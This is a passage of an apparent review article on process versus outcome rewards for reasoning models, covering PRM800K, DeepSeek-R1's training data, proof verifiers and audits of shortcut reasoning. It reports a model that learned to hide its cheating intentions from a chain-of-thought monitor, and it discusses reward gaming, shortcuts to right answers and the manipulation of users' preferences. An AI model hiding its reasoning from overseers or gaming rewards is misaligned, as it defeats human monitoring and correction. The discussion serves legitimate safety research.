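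As a remedy, they first collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor gaps got 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier, a language model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it. The verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

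A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as judged by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate.

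The team used the verifier as the reward model for a generator, which had to write a proof and then assess it. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gives itself, and *m* is the grade for its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is fundamentally flawed, so *s* is 0. A generator that claims a perfect proof (*s*′ = 1) gets nothing. One that gives itself 0 and explains the flaw accurately gets 0.24. Only a sound proof with an accurate self-assessment gets the full reward of 1.

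DeepSeek retrained the verifier as the generator improved, although it had earlier objected to PRMs because such retraining takes extra resources. It also automated the labelling, replacing human annotators in the last two rounds. The verifier examined each new proof many times, the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported, and a proof got a low score only if enough of those reports held up. In proofs checked by experts, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

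Shao and colleagues' verifier gives one score to a whole proof, so it avoids having to define a step and isn't a PRM in the usual sense. But the score depends on the reasoning, and the training started from expert judgements of that reasoning, as OpenAI's had in 2023. DeepSeek had rejected learned rewards for problems whose answers a program could check, but it built this one for proofs that no program could check.

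### Step scores for agents

Process rewards have also returned in research on agents, where the work is easier to divide into steps. Each action, such as editing a file or clicking a button, can count as one step.

*Orchard* (2026) measures how much a PRM adds to an already strong outcome reward. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by 7.7 points to 69.1%. Adding the PRM raised it to 69.7%, a difference of three problems. Training the model to match a stronger teacher gave 69.3%.

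*FLARE* (2026) reports a larger benefit, also for coding agents. It compares training on only the final pass-or-fail result with training that adds a reward model's step scores, keeping the starting model, data and number of attempts the same. Adding the step scores improved results on all four benchmarks, by 2.8 points on one. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer through its ordinary interface, adds the average step score to a score for the whole attempt and describes this as a weak form of process reward.

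Both *FLARE* and *SeekJudge* combine the step scores into one reward for the whole attempt. The generator learns that one attempt was better than another, but not directly which action made the difference. This loses much of the credit-assignment advantage claimed for PRMs, but averaging the scores, as *SeekJudge* does, prevents an agent from raising its reward merely by taking more steps. These are research experiments on fairly small models, and the gain in *Orchard* is small enough to be due to chance. They support using process scores to supplement outcome rewards, which is compatible with everything DeepSeek reported.

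### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI has disclosed much less about o1 than DeepSeek has about R1. When it announced o1 in September 2024, OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company did not explain what the training rewarded or whether it used PRM800K.

The announcement does show that OpenAI still used a learned reward model to choose among solutions. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI did not specify whether that function was an ORM or a PRM. This selection took place after training, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1.

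Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe, who all worked on PRM800K, are on OpenAI's list of contributors to o1, and press accounts trace the model back to the company's mathematics research. These links don't establish that OpenAI trained o1 with a PRM, since most of the people behind Math-Shepherd went on to build DeepSeek's R1 without one. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and a later version of o1 scored 79.2%, so a developer could reach that level without a PRM, but OpenAI may have taken another route.

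OpenAI has partly changed its view of supervising a model's reasoning. In 2023, it presented process supervision as a safety benefit. When it announced o1, it said that it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences, because it wanted to be able to monitor what the model was really thinking. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment in which they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on its tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The experiment did not test rewards for correct mathematical steps, which are a different kind of pressure. But it gives developers that rely on monitoring their models' reasoning a reason besides cost to be cautious about process rewards.

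## What data the reasoning models were trained on

OpenAI has not disclosed what data o1 was trained on, so the evidence about which data mattered comes mostly from DeepSeek's account of R1 and from experiments with open models. A kind of data can reasonably be said to have determined how quickly reasoning models improved if large gains followed soon after it became available, and if those gains stop or shrink a lot when a developer trains without it. The first condition rules out data that had been available for years with little effect, and the second rules out data that appeared shortly before the gains but did not cause them.

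| Kind of data | Available from | Example and size | Producer | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | May 2023 | PRM800K, about 800,000 labels | Hired annotators | Better choice among finished solutions | R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 |
| Monte Carlo labels | December 2023 | Math-Shepherd, about 440,000 labelled solutions | A language model and an answer key | Gains of 2 to 7 points from reinforcement learning in 7B models | The same R1-Zero result |
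| Problems with checkable answers | 2021 | MATH, 12,500 problems; R1, about 80,000 | Authors of contests, exams and textbooks | Small gains until 2024, then R1-Zero's | No public run at R1's scale |
| Mathematics-rich text | 2024 at this size | 120 billion tokens (Shao and colleagues) | Web authors; a classifier chose the pages | 13.6% on MATH for a 1.3B model | 3.0% on MATH |
| Long reasoning written by a model | January 2025 | About 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning | R1's intermediate versions and DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6% on AIME 2024 for a 32B model | 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone |

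Human step labels do not meet the second condition for R1, because R1-Zero learned without them. The timing also counts against them, since R1 appeared 20 months after PRM800K. Whether they meet the condition for o1 is still an open question.

Monte Carlo labels have a similar record. A program computes them from an answer key, so they aren't an independent source of information. DeepSeek tried them in early 2024, when Shao and colleagues used Math-Shepherd's method to build the training data for DeepSeekMath's reward model. Reinforcement learning then raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a useful but modest gain.

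### DeepSeek-R1's inventory

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes R1's training data by type, but DeepSeek has released only a sample of the data. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 on four sets of reasoning problems that a program could grade and on a general set scored by learned reward models. It also fine-tuned the model on supervised examples, which are finished answers for the model to imitate.

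| Domain | Prompts for reinforcement learning | Source of the reward | Supervised examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000 | Tests | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | Correct option | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | Correct option or number | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 66,000 | Learned reward models | 177,812 | 1,420 |

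The number of code problems is uncertain because the supplement's table gives a total of 17,000, while its text lists 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bug fixes. The four reasoning sets therefore contain about 80,000 or 88,000 problems in total.

The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so random guessing would earn the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

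Reasoning examples make up 78% of the 804,745 supervised examples. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, dropping any that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took some of them from the training data of its general model, DeepSeek-V3.

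Fixed rules could not grade all the reasoning examples, so DeepSeek-V3 graded some by comparing the answer with a reference. Under DeepSeek's sample prompt, V3 was to mark an answer incorrect if its conclusion was wrong or its key reasoning steps had major errors. V3's judgement of the reasoning therefore influenced R1's training data, but V3 gave one verdict on each whole solution and did not label individual steps.

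### The human work behind the data

DeepSeek still employed annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style before R1's first round of reinforcement learning. A language model produced more rewrites using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly for commercial reasons, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. Annotators also verified outputs for the non-reasoning tasks on which DeepSeek-V3 had written out its thoughts before answering. The supplement does not describe anyone labelling the steps of a mathematics solution.

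People outside DeepSeek did much of the human work behind R1. Contest organisers and textbook authors wrote problems and answers for students, and programmers wrote the bug reports and tests that DeepSeek took from GitHub. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had a model write programs to generate tests for them. It then used contestants' correct submissions to discard invalid tests and their incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed mistakes.

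*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human judgements of individual outputs from evaluation that a program can reuse on many outputs. PRM800K's labels are of the first kind. Each applies to one step in one solution, so a new solution needs new labels unless a reward model supplies them. An answer key is of the second kind because it can be used to grade any number of solutions to the same problem. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million training solutions were spread evenly over 80,000 prompts, each answer key or set of tests was used to grade about 67 of them.

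PRM800K's 800,000 step labels and R1's 26,000 mathematics prompts are different units, so counting problems gives a fairer idea of scale. PRM800K covers 12,000 problems, and R1's mathematics set has about twice as many. The gap is far larger in the number of solutions judged, with 75,000 in PRM800K and millions in R1-Zero's training. But a person who labels steps can reject a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, which an answer key can't do. Nobody has estimated how many hours people spent writing R1's problems and answers, so it isn't known which dataset took more human work.

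### Reinforcement learning on a model from before o1

R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, because its base model may have learned from other models' reasoning. DeepSeek trained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could have learned from those pages some of what later seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

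DeepSeek addressed this concern by repeating the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. No reasoning model was publicly available at the time, so the training data could not have included output from one. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did much better than Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version.

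| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek's version after reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

On a 30-problem contest, each of these leads is about four problems. The 2025 result is especially useful because the contest took place after Alibaba released the base model, so the model could not have memorised the problems in pretraining. A small model could evidently improve a lot at competition mathematics without human step labels or long reasoning copied from a reasoning model.

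The experiment is less informative about checkable answers, because the weaker model had learned from them too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, explain that Alibaba trained the Instruct version with GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. Its reward model had learned from 206,000 problems with six solutions each, marked right or wrong by their final answers. For this series of models, the reward in reinforcement learning was

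$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where *r*ₘ is the reward model's score, σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and *r*ᵥ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0, however well the reward model rates it.

Both versions of Qwen2-Math-7B were thus trained by reinforcement learning with information from answer keys. Something else must explain the difference between them, perhaps the length of the training, the choice of problems, the length allowed for solutions, or DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek did not report which problems it used for this run or how the base model scored beforehand, so it is unclear which of these factors were responsible. The result does suggest that the training method mattered a great deal once answer keys were available.

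The base model was also trained on plenty of ordinary reasoning. Its mathematical training text totaled about 700 billion tokens and included exam questions and web pages. Alibaba used a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to extract and refine questions and answers from this material and to write new ones. DeepSeek's experiment rules out long reasoning from o1 or its successors as a cause, but not shorter model-written solutions.

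### What the base model has already learned

DeepSeek attributed the failure of its early trials with other models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters to their limited capacity, but Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger. Training data may matter as much as size, and Qwen2-Math-7B was trained on an unusual amount of mathematics. DeepSeek did not name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, so nobody can compare its training data directly with Qwen2-Math-7B's.

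The base model matters because a model learns nothing from a problem unless at least one of its attempts succeeds. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, described this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. With 15 attempts per problem, a base model that has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt gets a useful signal from 79% of problems, whereas one with a 0.1% chance gets it from 1.5%. The weaker model would need about 50 times as many problems, or far more attempts at each, to get as many useful signals.

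Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, tested this dependence by changing the text a model was trained on. They first trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen improved substantially, but Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. Llama had started stating a final answer at once and then repeating itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

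Wang, Zhou and colleagues then continued Llama's pretraining on 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. With MegaMath-Web-Pro, a high-quality collection of mathematical web pages, Llama now gained significantly from it. With FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, Llama gained only a little and still ended up repeating itself. The results of reinforcement learning thus depended on the quality of the pretraining text as well as its subject. When the researchers extended this pretraining to 220 billion tokens, their Llama models roughly matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning.

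This is the best test of withholding any of the five kinds of data, because the text changed while the model, the problems and the reward stayed the same. The larger run is harder to interpret because a language model had rewritten its web pages, and some versions also learned from R1's reasoning. As a result, mathematics-rich text and model-written text are no longer fully separate categories.

In early 2024, Shao and colleagues assembled a mathematical corpus and compared it with others by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. Their corpus raised the model's score on MATH from 3.0% to 13.6%, while MathPile, which consists mostly of research papers, raised it to only 3.3%. In a related experiment, 400 billion tokens of general text left the score at 3.2%, so extra training alone didn't produce the gain.

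In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied how little pretraining exposure to a setting is enough for reinforcement learning to extend a skill to it. They used models with 100 million parameters and artificial arithmetic problems, so that they knew everything in the training data. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, pretraining covered one setting thoroughly and the other only through very simple problems. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the skill to it. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations.

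In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made it more reliable on those problems but did not increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond what the model had learned, that share rose on harder problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only where pretraining has left room for it and the problems are difficult but within reach. Experiments with such small models on artificial problems can't establish the thresholds for R1, but the results fit the contrast between Qwen and Llama.

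### The number and choice of problems

Researchers released many large collections of problems with answers in 2025, but most of the growth in open datasets came from filtering, rewriting and recombining existing material. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced these collections to their origins and attributed more than 99.7% of 1.45 million problems to 20 sources. The largest sources were Chinese school problems, with about 342,000, and olympiad problems, with about 297,000. Nearly a third of the problems came from sources the paper classes as synthetic or partly synthetic.

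Huang and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on five of these collections after removing problems that overlapped with the tests. Before training, the model averaged 18.6% on seven sets of mathematics problems. Each run used 500 updates with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts problems, the model saw at most 64,000 problems per run, including repeats. The third column is calculated from that limit.

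| Training set | Problems | Maximum passes through the set | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math-17k | 17,000 | 3.8 | 29.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | 1.6 | 26.1% |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 | 0.6 | 25.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 105,000 | 0.6 | 25.1% |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | 0.3 | 25.0% |

The smallest set gave the best result, but this doesn't show that more problems are useless, because the runs were too short to get through the three largest sets even once. Still, at this scale, adding problems offered a developer little benefit compared with using better ones. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the five sets ranked in a different order, and their results were within 1.4 points of each other.

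Repeating problems also seems to do little harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports that when data is scarce, the total amount of training matters more than the number of different problems, and that larger models learn more from the same data and computation. This helps explain how 26,000 mathematics problems could be enough for R1.

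Researchers were still using these small sets in 2026. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains on DeepScaleR, and *DLaR*, from November, trains all its models on DAPO-Math-17k. These are research experiments, and the leading developers may use far larger collections that they don't disclose.

### Reasoning written by other models

A model can learn very effectively from long reasoning written by another model. DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and 72.6% after supervised training alone on R1's roughly 800,000 examples. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

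Open collections of such reasoning soon followed. OpenR1-Math-220k, one of the sets Huang and colleagues compared, also includes R1's reasoning. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as having two to four R1 solutions per problem, at least one of which reaches the right answer.

Training on model-written reasoning can explain the gains in small models in 2025, because they improved immediately and a 32-billion-parameter model did much worse without it. It can't explain the first reasoning models, because someone first had to train a model to produce that reasoning. R1-Zero was trained without supervised examples of reasoning and still scored within two points of R1 on AIME 2024.

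R1's later training stages helped more with code. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, R1-Zero solved 17.1% and R1 solved 34.4%. The later stages combined supervised examples with further reinforcement learning, so the difference doesn't measure the value of the examples alone.

### Why the change came in 2024

MATH had supplied thousands of competition problems with checkable answers since 2021, so the availability of such problems didn't start the turn away from process reward models. Uesato and colleagues trained a model against final answers in 2022, with modest gains. By February 2024, DeepSeek had used GRPO to train a model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. This was more than five times as many mathematics questions as R1 later used, but accuracy on MATH rose by only 4.9 points. Some other change must have made training on checkable answers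 so much more effective by the end of 2024.

Stronger base models are the best-supported explanation, and mathematics-rich text is probably one reason they were stronger. The timing fits. Shao and colleagues collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages in early 2024, Alibaba had about 700 billion tokens of mathematical text for Qwen2-Math that summer, and by September its successor had more than a trillion. *OctoThinker* found that the gains from reinforcement learning largely disappeared without the right text. But a good base model was not enough by itself. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct scored only about a third as high on AIME 2024 as DeepSeek's version, which had the same base model.

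The training method changed as well. DeepSeekMath limited solutions to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, which left little room for a model to check its work or try another approach. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a collection of 2024 mathematics contests. A developer could not have trained a model to reason at such length under the old limit, whatever the data. Longer solutions and longer training runs also need much more computation, so the effects of method and computation are hard to separate.

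The difficulty of the problems may matter more than their number. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model already solved 82.9% of GSM8K before reinforcement learning, so many such questions would have produced groups in which every solution was correct, and GRPO learns nothing from those. R1's training set included Olympiad problems. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math, they selected for difficulty by keeping only the problems that their models solved between two and five times in eight attempts, which left 66,000. This filter resembles Zhang and colleagues' advice to train on problems that are difficult but within reach.

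No single kind of data clearly meets both conditions for the first reasoning models. Mathematics-rich text comes closest, but the controlled evidence for it is limited to models with at most a few billion parameters. DeepSeek's approach to R1 probably could not have succeeded without checkable answers, but these had been available for years. They became far more useful once base models could sometimes solve hard problems and developers let them write at length.

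### Experiments that nobody has published

No public experiment has compared human step labels, Monte Carlo labels and answer checks by training the same base model at R1's scale with each, at equal total cost. Of the missing comparisons, this one bears most directly on PRM800K. A fair version would need new step labels on the model's own solutions, since the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4. Nobody knows whether results from small trials, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, would hold over 10,000 training steps with a model of several hundred billion parameters.

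Applying R1's training method to a strong base model from 2022 or 2023 would be just as useful. If that model improved as R1-Zero did, the main obstacle had been method and computation; otherwise, it had been the base model. DeepSeek's unsuccessful early trials hint that it was the base model, but DeepSeek published too little about them to settle the matter.

Most developers also don't disclose what data their base models were trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of language models, points out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers starts from models whose pretraining data is secret. The Olmo 3 models were released with their pretraining data and a separate set of problems for reinforcement learning. Researchers could therefore remove mathematical text, model-written solutions or public step labels from the pretraining data,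 retrain the base model, and repeat the same reinforcement learning, though each retraining would be expensive.

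## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

A benchmark such as AIME gives full marks for a correct answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. OpenAI also hoped that step labels would make the reasoning sounder. To judge what developers gave up by training on final answers, we need to examine the reasoning as well as the scores.

### The safety argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022, a year before PRM800K, as an essay for their research organisation, Ought. They argued that developers should build AI systems by dividing tasks into steps that people understand and supervising each step. People often trust a plan before they can see its results. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. For some tasks,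 such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, results arrive too late to train on. Where results are available, a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction, which could learn to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage such actions. But the judges have to understand the task. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area, whereas judging each design decision takes an expert.

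In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages bad reasoning. In other tasks, a model might raise its score by manipulating people. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected the choice between process and outcome feedback to matter more outside mathematics.

### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that such a tax discourages developers from using safer methods, and that process supervision had a negative one because it was safer and also performed better. In the announcement, they qualified this with "at least in the math domain". If the result held more widely, developers would have a selfish reason to adopt process supervision.

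When Lightman and co-authors' announcement appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's experiments tested the claim about performance but not the claim about safety. OpenAI had graded its chosen solutions only by their final answers, and DeepMind's step labels had reduced flawed reasoning only slightly.

The performance advantage did not carry over to R1, for which DeepSeek found that a PRM's benefits did not justify the extra computation and engineering. By DeepSeek's account, step rewards had a positive alignment tax on problems with checkable answers, at least in those terms. Stuhlmüller and Byun had feared something like this. They thought that training a whole system on a measurable goal would almost always improve performance on that measure, and that outcome-based systems would be hard to abandon once established. The tax could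 still be negative where no program can check the result, because rewarding answers through automatic checks isn't an option there.

### Shortcuts on science problems

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., August 2026) audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competition-level collections and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert questions. The audit looked for shortcuts, which are solutions that replace an essential part of the derivation with a guess, a search or a recalled formula.

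One problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with a natural length of zero. The model got stuck on the tension, then correctly gave a parabola from memory and added two lines of justification. Another problem was to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. The model correctly chose thallium sulphate after confirming that the percentage matched, but never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

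Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions. Ren and colleagues used some of these labels to calibrate a panel of three language models, which judged the rest by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. The table shows solutions with correct answers separately for eight of the eleven models.

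| Model | Problems answered correctly | Share of right answers flagged | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
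| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but it ranks third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini, when answers reached through shortcuts don't count. Several of these models' developers have since released stronger ones.

The panel agreed with the experts on about 75% of the labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. That is plausible for the total, but less safe for a model with few flagged solutions, because false alarms could make up much of its count.

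Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut also covers some sound reasoning. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. They count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, unlike the thallium answer, which was poorly supported.

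Step labels might not have helped much against these shortcuts, because every line of a careful numerical search can be true. Ren and colleagues gave solutions with correct answers to a step checker modelled on ProcessBench. It flagged 85% of the shortcuts, but it also flagged 53% of the clean solutions, which a reward based on its verdicts would have penalised.

They also tried telling three of the models to avoid shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. The strictest instructions cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, while accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from sound solutions. On competition mathematics, different instructions raised the share of problems solved without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models sometimes take shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

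### Whether training on answers causes bad reasoning

Ren and colleagues conjecture that rewarding final answers encourages shortcuts, but don't claim to have shown it. A stuck model that guesses an answer and checks that it fits may earn the reward, while one that gives up earns nothing. They suggest a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture.

Their own results give the conjecture mixed support. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest rate of shortcuts. Rates mostly fell in newer models within a family, from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, before rising to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. If answer rewards were the main cause, one might expect the rate to rise with more reinforcement learning, but the developers haven't disclosed how the rewards changed between versions.

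*FAPO* (2025) tracked how often models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning during reinforcement learning. Before training, 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers from various models contained flawed reasoning. This share fell during training but never reached zero. *FAPO* describes these flawed solutions as useful early in training, when they help a model improve quickly, but harmful later, because they earn the same reward as sound solutions and so reinforce unreliable reasoning.

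Models can also learn this fault without any reward. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters to imitate valid solutions to artificial word problems. A program can check where every quantity in these problems comes from. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that uses the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands per manatee still gets the right total, but the program rejects it.

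The training problems took at most 15 operations, and on problems of that length, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together. With 23 operations, the model answered 58.0% of problems correctly, and 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic. Invalid reasoning behind right answers can therefore appear just because problems are harder than those in training. Ren and colleagues also found more shortcuts on harder problem sets, so a right answer seems to be weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones.

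### Rewards that require verified steps

In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test of the reward itself, using the same kind of 100-million-parameter models and artificial problems as in their pretraining experiments. A program knew the full solution to each problem and could check every step. One version of the reward was

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

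where *R*ₒᵤₜ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*ₚᵥ is the share of steps that are correct. A stricter version paid for a right answer only if every step was correct. Suppose a solution reaches the right answer with eight of its ten steps correct. It earns 1 if only the answer counts, 0.84 from the mixture with α = 0.2, and nothing from the strict reward.

The models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then attempted harder ones with 15 to 20. Including step checks in the reward raised their single-attempt success rate by 4% to 5%, and the strict reward also produced substantial gains. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and every step were right. The result therefore shows that the models wrote fully correct solutions more often, but not that they reached the right answer more often.

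Outside artificial problems, a developer usually needs a model to judge the reasoning, and that model can make mistakes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a reward model that scores reasoning against a rubric to reduce "miracle steps", in which a solution jumps to the right answer without justification. Training reduced these from 175 cases to 50, but another kind of flaw rose from 67 cases to 118, which the paper attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. A crude check can make reasoning less valid, as it did when Palandye and colleagues rewarded calculations that matched a reference solution.

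### Proofs and whole-argument grading

In proof problems, a program cannot judge the reasoning by checking the final answer, because the problem already states the conclusion. Good and bad proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational both end with that statement. Proofs can instead be written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. A developer can then reward only proofs in which every step is valid, without human labels or a learned judge. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

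DeepSeekMath-V2 instead writes proofs in ordinary language and grades them with a learned verifier. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually identified the real gaps in its own proof, a warning users would not get from a final answer alone.

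Grading a whole proof differs from the step-by-step process supervision of 2023 but has much the same aim. In OpenAI's terminology it might even count as outcome supervision, since Lightman and colleagues used that term for their large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, even though those verdicts depended on every step. But the safety argument for process supervision was that it rewards reasoning people endorse, and DeepSeekMath-V2's reward comes from a verifier trained on experts' judgements of reasoning.

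### Better answers and trustworthy reasoning

When a program can check the answer, step rewards have improved accuracy modestly or inconsistently compared with rewarding only the final answer. Rewarding the reasoning has reduced some of its flaws, but the cleanest demonstration used very small models on artificial problems.

Valid written reasoning also may not show how the model reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on solutions taken from unrelated problems. These models still answered about 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the shorter ones, even though the solutions they wrote had nothing to do with the question. The useful computation must have happened outside the stated argument. Step labels cover only what the model writes, so they can't reveal this mismatch when the written steps are sound.

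Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding visible reasoning may make it a less faithful guide to how a model reaches its decisions, so some researchers prefer not to reward it. Bowen Baker, a senior author of the paper, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who endorsed it, had all co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper also says process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment, developers might reasonably accept a small loss in their ability to monitor its reasoning.
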